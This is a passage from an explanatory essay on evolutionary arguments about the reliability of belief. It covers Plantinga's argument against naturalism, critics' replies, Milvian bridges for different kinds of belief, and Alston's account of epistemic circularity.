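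The idea is older than Plantinga. In 1879 Arthur Balfour, later the British prime minister, argued that evolutionists refute themselves. He said they start from basic beliefs they treat as certain, infer that nature produced all beliefs, and conclude that any belief, including the basic ones, is doubtful. In 1947 C. S. Lewis argued that if nature is all there is, every thought results from "irrational causes". In *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*, Oppy replies to Balfour that evolutionists don't need certainty, because it is enough to find their beliefs more plausible than the alternatives. He replies to Lewis that a tree in the garden isn't rational either, but it is a good cause of the thought that there is a tree in the garden.

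Oppy also discusses the philosopher Richard Taylor, who imagined stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. A traveller who thinks the stones fell that way by accident should not treat them as evidence of being in Wales. Taylor thought the same was true of senses that arose without a purpose. But natural selection differs from such an accident because it can connect what we perceive with what is around us. Plantinga's version is harder to answer because he asks how likely selection is to do this.

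### Plantinga's argument

Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, defines naturalism as the belief that there is no God or anything like God. He has no quarrel with evolution itself, which he thinks God could have guided. He counts our minds as reliable if the great bulk of our beliefs are true, and elsewhere, as Fábiková (2021) notes in *Adaptivity and Truth*, he sets the threshold at three quarters. The argument has four steps:

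1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or we cannot tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason to doubt that their own mind is reliable.
3. This is also a reason to doubt every belief their mind produces.
4. Those beliefs include naturalism and evolution, so nobody who understands the argument can rationally accept both.

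Plantinga's argument does not show that naturalism is false. A naturalist who loses his reason to trust his beliefs may still be right, just as a man who learns that his clock has stopped may still be right about the time. Plantinga can make the argument without distrusting his own mind because he rejects naturalism and is only working out what would follow from it.

The argument starts from the fact that selection acts on behaviour. A creature survives because it moves away from the tiger, whatever it is thinking. Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland as saying that the main job of a nervous system is to get the body parts where they should be, and that truth "definitely takes the hindmost". So beliefs can affect survival only through what they lead a creature to do.

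Plantinga imagines creatures like us on another planet and lists four ways their beliefs might be related to their behaviour. First, their beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. Second, they might cause it, but not because of their content, meaning what the creature believes. Most naturalists are materialists, who think a belief is something like a structure of nerve cells, and Plantinga finds it hard to see how anything but the structure's physical properties could move a muscle. Third, the content might affect behaviour but harm the creature, which he thinks unlikely enough to ignore. Fourth, the content might affect behaviour and help the creature survive, as common sense suggests.

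He puts the chance that content has no effect at 0.7, and the chance that the creatures' minds would then be reliable at 0.2. If content does affect behaviour, he allows a 0.9 chance that their minds are reliable. The overall probability of reliability is then

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

Plantinga admits that these figures are very rough, but he says that changing them would make little difference. One of his own variations, an even chance that the content of a belief affects behaviour, raises the result to 0.55, and a 90 per cent chance would raise it to 0.83. The first step therefore depends mostly on whether naturalists can explain how what we believe affects what we do.

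The 0.2 is doubtful too. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober (1998) point out that two things can occur together without either causing the other. In some populations, for example, the same gene produces both resistance to malaria and anaemia. Events in the brain might likewise produce both a belief and the behaviour that suits it. They conclude that nobody can tell without further evidence how reliable such creatures would be.

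### The man who wants to pet the tiger

Plantinga considers even 0.9 generous, because false beliefs can produce safe behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a hungry tiger. Paul thinks it is a large, friendly cat and wants to pet it, but he also thinks the best way to pet it is to run away from it, so he runs and survives. Paul might instead take the tiger's appearance as the starting signal for a race he wants to win.

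Fábiková points out that Plantinga's Paul, like the person who believed in the snakes but hated searching for them, is safe only while an odd desire cancels out a false belief. She adds that Plantinga describes what we can conceive of, but his premise is about what is likely to evolve. To support that premise, he would need a general way of forming beliefs that could have evolved, produces mostly false beliefs and still keeps its owner alive. Fitelson and Sober add that a useful trait cannot spread unless it first arises. Machine guns would help zebras fight off lions, and the eyes in the back of the head that Feldman imagined would also be useful, but neither trait arose.

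Plantinga has a more systematic example. Suppose Paul thinks that every plant and animal is a witch, and can refer to things only as "that witch". Then whenever he thinks that a witch has ripe fruit, his belief is false because there are no witches, but he still gets the fruit. Fábiková doubts that such a language could evolve, because its speakers could say "that witch is blooming" but never just "that is blooming".

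Even if it could, Paul's beliefs would track the truth about many things. The difference between a tree with ripe fruit and one without would lead him to think that one witch had ripe fruit and the other did not. By Plantinga's count nearly all his beliefs are false, but they share a single mistake, and removing the witches from them would leave a good account of the local fruit trees. The example shows that selection can leave a false general picture of the world in place if it makes no difference to what people do, but not that selection would leave people wrong about where the fruit is.

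### One thousand beliefs

Some materialists answer the worry about content by saying that having a certain content just *is* having certain physical properties in the brain, so if those properties cause behaviour, so does the content. Plantinga replies that the properties would move the muscles in the same way whether the content was true or false. He concludes that each belief has about an even chance of being true, and that if a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

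The arithmetic is correct. The problem is the same as finding the chance of at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. If C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose which k beliefs are true, the chance is

[C(1000, 750) + C(1000, 751) + … + C(1000, 1000)] / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹

But the result assumes that each belief has an even chance of being true and that the beliefs are independent of one another. The table shows what happens if either assumption changes.

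| Assumption about the 1,000 beliefs | Chance that at least 750 are true |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| Independent, each with a 70 per cent chance | About 0.03 per cent |
| Independent, each with an 80 per cent chance | More than 99.99 per cent |
| From ten separate sources, each equally likely to be always right or always wrong | 5.5 per cent |
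| From one source, whose share of true beliefs is equally likely to be anything from none to all | 25 per cent |

A person's beliefs are not independent of one another. A woman who sees a tiger in a tree also believes that there is an animal in the tree and that the tree is not empty, and if the first belief is true, so are the others. Her beliefs about the tiger, the river and her children's faces also all depend on her eyesight. In the last two rows, each belief still has an even chance of being true, but a high score is no longer almost impossible because the beliefs tend to be right or wrong together.

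Plantinga could accept this and reply that 25 per cent is still low. His claim that a belief has an even chance of being true matters more. He argues that truth makes no difference to whether a belief is useful, so a belief could equally well be true or false. But ignorance doesn't always justify an even chance. If berries grow on just one of ten bushes, a randomly chosen belief about which bush it is has a one in ten chance of being true. Fitelson and Sober say that nobody has found a consistent rule for turning ignorance into equal probabilities.

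They also question the step from Churchland's point to Plantinga's. If we already know that a storm is coming, a low barometer reading gives us no further evidence that it will rain, but barometers remain useful to people who have not seen the forecast. Similarly, if we already know that some beliefs produce useful behaviour, whether they are true may make no further difference to their spread. True beliefs could still be much more likely than false ones to produce useful behaviour.

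### What makes a belief about water?

Boudry and Vlerick explain why this is likely by distinguishing truth's effect on behaviour from its effect on whether that behaviour is beneficial, which Plantinga conflates. Someone who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not the belief is true, and to that extent Plantinga is right that truth makes no difference to behaviour. But eating the mushroom is good for the person only if it is safe, which is the content of the belief. The same brain state therefore helps the person when the belief is true and harms them when it is false.

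This answer assumes that the brain state that leads people to eat a mushroom is the belief that it is safe. Plantinga questions this assumption. He imagines the first creature to have a belief, an early member of the tiny worm species *C. elegans*. Some property of its nervous system makes it behave usefully and also gives it a belief. He says that the property's usefulness gives us no reason to think the belief is true.

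Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief*, replies that we cannot attach any content we like to any brain state. He compares having a particular content to scoring enough points on a list of properties. No single property is essential, but some are properties of causing a certain action in a certain situation. If a brain state makes a very thirsty man walk five miles south, that counts heavily towards its being the belief that there is water five miles south, and hardly at all towards its being the belief that Paris is the capital of Bolivia. If the only water within reach is there, his belief is true and he survives. A man whose brain state sends him north probably believes that there is water to the north, and he dies because he is wrong.

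Law argues that this would work even if content had no effect on behaviour. Selection would favour brain states that send thirsty people towards water, and those states would mostly be true beliefs about where water is. If he is right, naturalists do not have to solve the problem behind Plantinga's 0.7 to trust their minds.

Boudry and Vlerick make the same point with an old calculator. Swapping the printed labels on the 3 and 4 keys doesn't change how the calculator works, but this doesn't show that changing the keys' meanings would make no difference. A key stands for 3 because of how it is connected to the rest of the machine. Plantinga compared a belief's content to a ball's being a birthday present, which has no effect on whether the ball breaks a window. Boudry and Vlerick think this comparison treats content like a printed label.

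Law calls his proposal only a suggestion, and he allows that Plantinga might show that naturalism makes such connections unlikely. His example also assumes that the man is thirsty. If Paul can have odd desires, his running away does not show what he believes about the tiger. But people use the same beliefs for many purposes, so the more we see of Paul, the harder it becomes to interpret him as a man who wants to pet tigers. Law's proposal doesn't rule out beliefs about witches, since a man who believes there is a water-witch five miles south will also walk there.

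Plantinga also argues that creatures can flee from predators without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick agree that bacteria do well without beliefs, but they think this is irrelevant once a species relies on beliefs to guide its actions. Most organisms live well without wings, but wings are still useful to birds, whose ancestors came to depend on flight. Boudry and Vlerick call this "adaptive path dependency". They also cite Evan Fales's argument that the brain uses a lot of energy to form beliefs, and so probably would not have evolved to do it if beliefs made no difference to behaviour.

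Plantinga and his critics have continued to argue about the content of beliefs. Ruth Millikan holds that what a mental state represents depends on the function it evolved to perform. Plantinga criticised her theory in 2011, and she replied that he had severely misread it, according to exapologist's blog post *Millikan's Reply to Plantinga* (2012). Paul Draper objected on the website Internet Infidels that a growing number of naturalists reject materialism. Plantinga replied there in *Against “Sensible” Naturalism* (2007), arguing again that materialists cannot explain why useful beliefs should be true. That argument has less force against naturalists who are not materialists.

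Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, tried to avoid the problem by redefining truth. He argued that Darwinians should call a belief true if it fits with our other beliefs and our experience, rather than if it matches a world independent of our minds. Lemos (2002), in *Theism, Evolutionary Epistemology, and Two Theories of Truth*, objects that Ruse's reasons for this have no essential connection with evolution. Ruse says that we can know a world outside our minds only through our own perception and thought, and Lemos asks how else we could know it. Ruse's definition also counts too many beliefs as true. Paul's belief that trees are witches may fit his other beliefs and everything he sees, but it is still false.

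### How much should a naturalist doubt?

Fitelson and Sober argue that even if Plantinga's first step is correct and reliability is improbable, naturalists don't have to doubt everything they believe. Plantinga sets a high standard for reliability, and people can fall short of it even if most of their beliefs are true. If 1,000 independent beliefs each have a 70 per cent chance of being true, it is almost certain that fewer than three quarters of them are true, but it is still reasonable to be 70 per cent confident of each one. To show that naturalists should doubt everything, Plantinga would have to show that they cannot trust even a sizeable minority of their beliefs.

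Fitelson and Sober also say that Plantinga assumes naturalists have no information about their reliability except that their minds evolved. Naturalists may have other grounds for trusting their minds, or may think that this trust needs no theoretical support. They also shouldn't give up a belief merely because they can't calculate its probability. Many people who know that birds fly have no idea how probable this makes the theory of relativity, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

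Plantinga himself uses the example of a thermometer from a factory whose owner hates technology and makes at least some of the instruments unreliable. Nobody can say how likely this thermometer is to be accurate, but few people would trust it without other information. This comparison is better than the one with birds, because an instrument's origin affects whether it works. But the buyer knows that the owner is sabotaging thermometers, while the naturalist knows only that selection acts on behaviour. If the factory's thermometers sold only when they helped people avoid frostbite, the owner's indifference to accuracy would be less worrying.

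The buyer could also check the thermometer against another one. Plantinga thinks naturalists have no equivalent, because any test would have to use the very faculties in doubt. Moon, in *Debunking Morality*, compares this with the debate about evolution and moral values, which also depends on what beliefs people may use in answering a doubt. He concludes that realists can appeal to some of their moral beliefs without begging the question. If naturalists may likewise appeal to what they have learned about eyes and brains, Plantinga's doubt is much easier to answer.

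Boudry and Vlerick object to the third step as well. Many people developed the theory of evolution over generations, using written records, mathematics and microscopes. The theory even contradicts an intuition that probably helped our ancestors, that each species has a fixed essence. Science can therefore be more reliable than the unaided minds that started it. This answer does not help if our minds are wholly unreliable, because somebody has to read the instruments. But it does help if they are right fairly often, which is all that Fitelson and Sober think naturalists need.

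Some philosophers think that Plantinga's argument survives these criticisms. *Naturalism and Darwin's Doubt*, a 2003 dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, examines the main objections published by then and concludes that they all fail. Plantinga has admitted one mistake in a separate argument that he called "preliminary". He had argued that naturalism is probably false because our minds are almost certainly reliable and naturalism makes this unlikely. He also treated naturalism and theism, the belief in God, as the only serious alternatives and as comparably probable to begin with.

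Fitelson and Sober showed that these claims are inconsistent if "comparably" means "about equally". If naturalism and theism each have a probability of one half, and reliability has a probability of 0.2 on naturalism and 1 on theism, then the overall probability of reliability is 0.6, which is not close to certainty. In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga concedes that the preliminary argument contained an error but says that the main argument is unaffected. He is right that the main argument's four steps do not depend on the preliminary argument.

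### Does belief in God help?

Plantinga thinks evolution gives theists no reason to distrust their beliefs. If God created humans in his own image, he would want them to be able to know things, and he could have guided evolution to bring this about. Fitelson and Sober reply that theists cannot prove that their minds are reliable either, because they have to rely on their own reasoning to conclude that there is a God who does not deceive them.

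This doesn't quite answer Plantinga. He says that naturalists have a particular reason to doubt that their minds are reliable, and that theists do not. He isn't asking naturalists to prove reliability. To show that theists are in the same position, a critic has to find something in theism that makes reliability doubtful.

People's systematic mistakes, such as judging that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, may be evidence against theism. Fitelson and Sober say evolution leads us to expect minds that are good at practical matters and worse at theology and theoretical science, while it is unclear why an all-powerful and benevolent God would make them this way. Theists can answer that God had other purposes, but then it is less obvious that he would have made our minds reliable. Boudry and Vlerick suggest that Plantinga's argument counts against religious belief.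 Such belief comes naturally to people, so if useful false beliefs are common, it is one of the first we should suspect. Plantinga mentions that naturalists regard religion as false but adaptive.

Oppy discusses a narrower version of the argument, which concerns only metaphysical beliefs, meaning beliefs about the ultimate nature of reality, such as naturalism and theism. He agrees that our minds do not reliably produce true metaphysical beliefs, because metaphysicians disagree about almost everything. But he thinks this is as much a problem for theists as for naturalists.

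He does not conclude that either should stop having such beliefs. Suppose someone has 100 independent metaphysical beliefs and is 60 per cent confident of each. They should expect to be right about 60 of them, with only a little over a 0.1 per cent chance of being right about 75 or more. By Plantinga's standard they have good reason to think themselves unreliable, but they can still consistently think that each belief is more likely true than false.

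A reader can reject Plantinga's conclusion that naturalism defeats itself and still accept his point that our ancestors' survival is not enough to show that their beliefs were true. We also need a reason to think that true beliefs helped them act successfully, and we have a much better one for beliefs about tigers and water than for beliefs about whether nature is all there is. Fitelson and Sober add that a way of thinking that works well in the environment where it evolved may work badly in a new one, but that the same rule of logic may be useful both for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. Naturalists who accept this will be less sure of naturalism than of everyday beliefs about tigers and water, and theists have the same reason to be less sure of theism.

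## Which kinds of belief does an evolutionary explanation support?

Beliefs about tigers and water seem more reliable than beliefs about whether nature is all there is, because our ancestors' lives depended on being right about tigers and water. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths ask whether each kind of belief helped our ancestors because it was true. On their view, an evolutionary explanation supports a kind of belief if its truth is what made it helpful, but not if false beliefs would have helped just as much.

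Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins call a link between truth and evolutionary success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle in 312 where the emperor Constantine defeated his rival Maxentius. According to tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. Few historians would now explain a battle that way, but a hunter may well find a deer because he is right about where it went. Griffiths and Wilkins say there is a Milvian bridge for a kind of belief if the facts it concerns are connected with its evolutionary success in a way that makes it reasonable to accept and act on beliefs of that kind.

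### Fitness and truth

Looking for such links makes sense because, as Wilkins and Griffiths argue, truth can be a means to fitness. Stich and others sometimes suggest that selection favoured fitness *instead of* truth, which would make the search pointless, but Wilkins and Griffiths reply that this confuses an end with a means. Some frogs signal to one another by holding up a back leg and waving the foot. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured this signal because it is quiet and does not attract predators, or because it works where a call would be hard to hear. The second explanation is likelier, since leg-waving evolved several times in species that live by fast, noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether leg-waving evolved to overcome noise or to increase fitness, because it increased fitness by overcoming noise. In the same way, a belief about a tiger can increase fitness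 by being true.

This answers an objection but does not show that beliefs help by being true. For that, Wilkins and Griffiths, like Fales, rely on the brain's energy use. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but takes about 20 per cent of its oxygen, and they find it hard to see what basic function thinking could have other than tracking the truth. But the brain also does other work, such as moving the limbs, so its oxygen use alone does not show what beliefs are for. Better evidence is that actions usually fail when people are wrong about their surroundings.

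Wilkins and Griffiths attribute people's many mistakes to the limited resources that any animal has. In their view, an animal tracks truth as well as possible if it obtains as much relevant truth as its resources allow and tolerates no more error than it must. People's mistakes do not show that selection did not favour tracking truth, just as rabbits' occasional failures to escape predators do not show that selection did not favour escaping.

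### Everyday beliefs

An evolutionary explanation supports everyday beliefs about objects because, as with the belief that a mushroom is safe to eat, acting on them usually helps only if they are true. These beliefs need not describe the world as physicists do. The physicist Arthur Eddington remarked that his solid writing table was, in physics, mostly empty space, but most people who call a table solid mean only that it is solid enough to hold something like a lamp, and it is. Other animals see ultraviolet colours that people can't. Wilkins and Griffiths think there are many useful ways of classifying things, and that they are useful because reality constrains them.

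But a kind of belief can pass the test and still usually be false. Boucher (2020) raises this objection in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*. Someone who takes every rustle in the grass for a snake is nearly always wrong, but the habit is useful only because some rustles are snakes. One of Boucher's examples is an experiment by the psychologist John Garcia, who gave rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. Afterwards the rats avoided that taste. Wild rats fall ill for many reasons, so they probably often blame the wrong food, but the habit protects them from poison.

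Boucher concludes that Wilkins and Griffiths have shown that our ways of forming everyday beliefs have the function of tracking the truth, but not how often they succeed. A sceptic can therefore accept that selection favoured these ways for tracking the truth, and still say we have no reason to think them reliable.

Boucher is right that the test does not measure reliability, but there is some reason to think that many everyday beliefs are reliable. One suggestion, which Boucher finds speculative, is that humans can form more true beliefs than other species because they devote so many resources to their brains. A stronger reason is that people, unlike rats avoiding a taste, use the same belief for many purposes, and an error that is safe for one purpose is often harmful for another. Beliefs with many uses are therefore more likely to be reliable, though this does not show how many of them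 are true.

Boucher would rather not rely on evolution to justify everyday beliefs. G. E. Moore thought he was more certain that he had two hands than any sceptic could be of the premises of an argument against it. Boucher agrees, and thinks we can start from the knowledge that most of our everyday beliefs are true and then use evolution to explain why they are. In the same way, nobody needs biology to know that peacocks have large tails, but biology explains why they do. This approach will reassure people who already trust their senses, but it gives people who doubt them no reason to stop doubting.

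### Scientific beliefs

Selection did not favour people for understanding calculus or subatomic particles, so no direct Milvian bridge links the truth of scientific beliefs to evolutionary success. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that there is an indirect one. If evolution gives us no reason to distrust our ordinary judgement, we can use that judgement to examine scientists' data, arguments and methods. We can also use it to find its own faults, as people did by measuring the lines in optical illusions.

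In *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, Vlerick and Broadbent agree that the general sceptic is wrong to say that evolution makes all our beliefs untrustworthy. But they warn that refuting the sceptic shows only that some of our beliefs may be trustworthy, without showing which.

They also doubt that everyday beliefs can support science, because the two often conflict. People tend to think that a moving object carries a kind of push inside it and naturally comes to rest. This works well for thrown stones and pushed carts, which friction slows down. But according to Newton's laws, an object keeps moving until something stops it. Selection favoured people who could predict where a stone would land, even if they misunderstood its motion.

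This would be a serious problem if scientific theories were extensions of common sense, but the indirect bridge requires only that people can use ordinary observation to check theories. Someone who rolls a ball across grass, floorboards and ice can see that it goes further each time, and may begin to suspect that the ground is stopping it. She uses eyes that evolved for everyday purposes to correct a belief that served the same purposes. An evolutionary explanation supports her observations and simplest inferences, and her theory is as reliable as the checks she makes with them.

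Vlerick and Broadbent recommend that people examine each way of forming beliefs separately for each subject, and ask whether they would have noticed if it were going wrong. Engineers who are wrong about the strength of a rope will probably find out, while philosophers who are wrong about whether anything exists beyond nature may never find out.

They think people can correct common sense because people aim at truth and judge beliefs by standards such as coherence, simplicity and predictive accuracy. Vlerick calls this an "epistemic orientation". They suggest that it evolved because our ancestors' surroundings kept changing, so fixed habits of judgement were not enough. This is a guess, like Papineau's gene for wanting the truth, but it would help explain how valuing truth could make a species more reliable than its instincts.

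### Religious beliefs

Wilkins and Griffiths argue that religious beliefs fail the test because, on all the leading theories of how they evolved, false ones would have spread as easily as true ones. On one theory, religious commitment is a hard-to-fake sign of belonging to a community, and so it wins the community's help. Constantine's Christian battle standard would then have helped him by showing his mostly Christian troops that he was one of them. The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks religion spread because it made groups more cohesive. Others regard it as a by-product of a tendency to see intentions behind events. People who readily suspect a hidden agent will sometimes suspect one that does not exist, just as a bird that flees from every large shape overhead will flee from some harmless ones.

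Wilkins and Griffiths have to reconcile this with their view that thinking evolved to track the truth. They compare useful false beliefs to the colours of harmless insects that look like poisonous ones. The disguise works only because the poisonous insects exist. Likewise, a belief that binds a group together whether or not it is true could evolve only in creatures that already relied on true beliefs about other things.

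In *Did natural selection select for true religious beliefs?* (2020), Van Eyghen and Bennett argue opposite sides. Van Eyghen suggests that if there is a spiritual world, people need true beliefs to find their way around it, just as they need true beliefs about rivers and cliffs. He thinks those who are right about God will deal with God more successfully and live holier lives. Bennett denies that true religious beliefs bring evolutionary success. Van Eyghen's proposal seems to leave out a step, since holier people do not necessarily leave more descendants, and selection favours only those who do. Wilkins and Griffiths remark that no serious theologian would judge between two religions by how many children their followers raise.

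Religious beliefs may still be true even though they fail the test, and Wilkins and Griffiths accept that there may be independent reasons for them. For example, a philosopher might argue that the universe must have had a first cause. If evolution gives people no reason to distrust their reasoning in general, it gives them no special reason to distrust their reasoning about this argument, and they should judge it on its merits.

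### Moral beliefs

Darwin thought that people would have different moral beliefs if they lived differently. If they were raised in the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. On this view, creatures come to approve of whatever helps them reproduce, whether or not it is right. Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that there is no Milvian bridge for moral beliefs either.

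As with the value of truth, people who are not realists about morality can reply that evolution cannot have led anyone to miss independent moral facts, because there are none. Religious believers cannot easily give a similar reply, because most of them think that God exists whatever anyone believes. Isserow points out in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* that the argument against moral beliefs is only as strong as the evidence for its account of how they evolved.

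Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, rejects the contrast between moral beliefs and perception. He imagines creatures that will survive only if they get into a cave blocked by a boulder. In Open Sesame, the boulder moves if a creature says "open sesame". In Traffic Stop, the boulder carries a traffic light and moves only if the creature names the colour showing. Selection will favour creatures that give the right signal in both cases. In Traffic Stop the creatures need to see the light, while in Open Sesame they can be born with a tendency to say the words. Perception resembles Traffic Stop. Dogramaci thinks our basic moral beliefs, such as that parents ought to look after their children, resemble Open Sesame, because basic moral truths never change and so nobody needs to detect changes in them.

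If so, why does it seem that selection favours truth only in perception? Dogramaci's answer concerns the word "true". Suppose the light can show thousands of shades. To say what selection favoured, a biologist would have to begin:

*Selection favoured creatures that said "red" when the light was red, "green" when it was green, "yellow" when it was yellow, and so on.*

Nobody could finish this sentence, so the biologist says instead:

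*Selection favoured creatures that gave the true signal.*

Here "true" only saves the trouble of listing every shade. In the moral case there is very little to list, so the biologist can say:

*Selection favoured creatures that believed they ought to look after their children.*

The word "true" does not appear in an evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs, so truth seems to have played no part in forming them. Dogramaci concludes that this impression comes from the limits of language, and that evolution can explain reliable moral beliefs as well as it explains reliable perception.

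He seems right about the word, but the contrast remains without it. The sentence about colours has to mention the light as well as what the creatures said about it, because "red" opened the cave only when the light was red. To make the moral sentence match, the biologist would have to add "when they ought to look after them", which would not help explain why those creatures survived. Dogramaci could reply that the addition explains nothing only because basic moral truths hold in every possible situation, and that we learn nothing by imagining impossible ones. But Wilkins and Griffiths are asking what explains a belief's success, and it is enough to say that the parents' belief led them to feed their children and that the children lived.

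Dogramaci also argues that a signal's meaning depends on what makes it succeed. If saying "red" opened the cave when the light was green, "red" would mean green. Similarly, he thinks our moral beliefs will tend to be accurate because their content depends on the part they play in our lives. But the belief about children succeeded because children with caring parents survived. If its content came from this alone, it would seem to mean only that care keeps children alive, which is true but is not what a realist means by a duty. Dogramaci leaves the explanation of what gives moral beliefs their distinctively moral content as a separate task. He also admits that he assumes there are moral truths, and says we make a similar assumption about colours. His argument may reassure people who already accept moral truths, but it gives doubters little reason to accept them.

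### Logic

Evolutionary explanations do not support all beliefs about truth equally. One such belief is that most of our everyday beliefs are true. Selection need not have favoured this general belief, because an animal can find its food without ever thinking that its eyes are usually right. The general belief gets its support from the particular beliefs it describes. That support is good for beliefs about nearby objects that guide many actions, but weaker for alarms, such as the belief that a rustle is a snake, and for positive illusions, which Boucher finds hard to fit into Wilkins and Griffiths's account. It is therefore safer to believe that people can usually see what is in front of them than to believe that one is usually right.

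Basic logic is a less obvious case. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter explains that our reasoning is reliable because we follow rules that never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. It is harder to explain how we came to have such rules, and it would be an amazing coincidence if we had them by accident.

Suppose an animal believes that a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it is not in the far one. The animal will be safer if it concludes that the predator is in the near one. In a sense this conclusion tells it nothing new, since it follows from what the animal already believed. Schechter thinks reasoning helps by putting information into a form that can guide action. Someone may believe that there is a glass of water either here or in the next room, and that it is not here, but she won't go to the next room to get it until she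 puts the two beliefs together.

Rules like this were useful because they preserved truth, so there is a Milvian bridge for reasoning about predators and water. Our ancestors did not need to reason about the geology of Mars, though, and people trust the same rules there. Schechter's explanation is that general rules are simpler than restricted ones. Compare:

- From "p or q" and "not q", infer p.
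- From "p or q" and "not q", infer p, but only if p and q are about predators, food or shelter.

A general rule of reasoning is shorter than one limited to certain subjects, and a creature that uses it does not have to check the subject first. Selection for reasoning that was accurate on a few subjects and took little effort would therefore have produced rules that are accurate on every subject. Schechter calls our reliability about logic "a byproduct of a byproduct". Being right about which statements are logically true is a byproduct of reasoning reliably in general, which is itself a byproduct of reasoning reliably about useful things.

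Sound reasoning is a by-product closely tied to accuracy, although by-products often seem less trustworthy than adaptations. Schechter says that it would be different if sound reasoning were a side effect of something like large ears. He also answers Stich's point that a quick, rough method may be better than a reliable one. Deduction is too slow to help someone escape from a tiger, but it suits long-term planning, where people have time to think and mistakes can be serious. There also does not seem to be a less reliable rule of logic that would take less effort to use.

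Schechter offers this only as a possible explanation and says the details would take a great deal of empirical work to fill in. His account is compatible with the mistakes people make in experiments, which he mostly regards as slips in applying sound rules. The philosopher Hartry Field has a more basic objection. He doubts that selection for accepting the correct logic, whatever it is, differs from selection for accepting a particular logic that happens to be correct. Logic could not have been different, so we cannot ask whether our rules would have been just as useful if they had been wrong.

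The laws of logic could not have been different, but we can compare our rules of inference with others that creatures might have used. Suppose an animal correctly believed that a predator was in one of two groves and that it was not in the far one, but concluded that it was in neither. Suppose the animal then walked into the near grove and was killed. To explain its death, a biologist has to mention that its premises were true and its conclusion false. The soundness of a rule therefore helps explain why creatures that used it survived.

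### Success and value

The belief that true beliefs lead to success is perhaps the best supported. Dogramaci, much like auf der Straße, treats it as a summary of many particular cases. For example, a thirsty woman who thinks the river is to the north and walks north will reach it if it is there. Anyone who accepts the cases has accepted the generalisation. People don't need a special instinct about truth to believe it, because they can learn each case from experience.

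The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that if "true" is only a way of avoiding long lists, then "selection favoured our minds because they tended to form true beliefs" must also stand for a list. It would mean that our ancestors benefited because their minds tended to hold the belief that tigers are dangerous if tigers are dangerous, the belief that there is life on other planets if there is, and so on without end. Pruss concludes that people who hold this view of truth cannot give an evolutionary account of why our minds aim at truth.

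The claim that truth itself helped our ancestors, and not just truth about particular things such as tigers and rivers, overstates what selection did. It covers beliefs about life on other planets as well as beliefs about tigers, and only being right about tigers saved lives. The search for Milvian bridges avoids this problem because it considers each kind of belief separately.

As with religious and moral beliefs, an evolutionary explanation does not support the belief that truth is valuable for its own sake. Holding that belief would have helped our ancestors just as much if truth had no value in itself. Realists about the value of truth have to support the belief in some other way, just as a religious believer might argue for a first cause.

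## Can we check our own reliability without arguing in a circle?

Griffiths and Wilkins use the theory of evolution to find out which kinds of belief people can trust. But people arrived at that theory by looking at fossils and living animals, remembering what they saw and reasoning about it. Anyone who doubts eyesight, memory and reasoning has equal reason to doubt the theory. A laboratory test of eyesight has the same problem, because somebody has to look at the results.

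The philosopher William Alston called this difficulty epistemic circularity. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief, such as eyesight, with premises that come from that source. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, gives the example of a person who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To find out whether she is right, someone else can look out of the window, or set up a camera and look at the photographs. Suppose a researcher collects many such cases, finds that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. This conclusion is not one of the researcher's premises, but the researcher had to trust the senses to get each premise. Appeals to successful predictions or to agreement among observers also rely on the senses, because people have to watch the predictions come true and listen to the other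 observers.

Some circular arguments add no support for their conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time it reads "full", she notes the reading and also notes that the tank is full. After many notes with no mismatch, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. But she never looked in the tank, so a broken gauge would have given her the same record.

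Alston nevertheless thinks a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Perhaps a person who sees a goldfinch, and has no reason to doubt her eyes, is justified in believing it is there without first showing that her eyes are reliable. If so, the researcher is justified in accepting the premises, and they support the conclusion. The stricter view, that we must know a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, leads to the problem of the criterion. We would have to confirm a source before learning anything, but confirming it would require already having learned something.

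Alston admits that such an argument cannot persuade anyone who really distrusts the senses. He later added that a believer in crystal balls could defend crystal-gazing in the same way. His view therefore allows people to be justified in trusting their senses, but it does not help them decide which sources deserve trust.

### No reason to think we are right

Some philosophers think this difficulty is itself a reason for doubt. The philosopher Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, separates two principles that debunkers tend to run together:

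- People should give up a belief if they have *no good reason to think it is right*.
- People should give up a belief if they have *good reason to think it is mistaken*.

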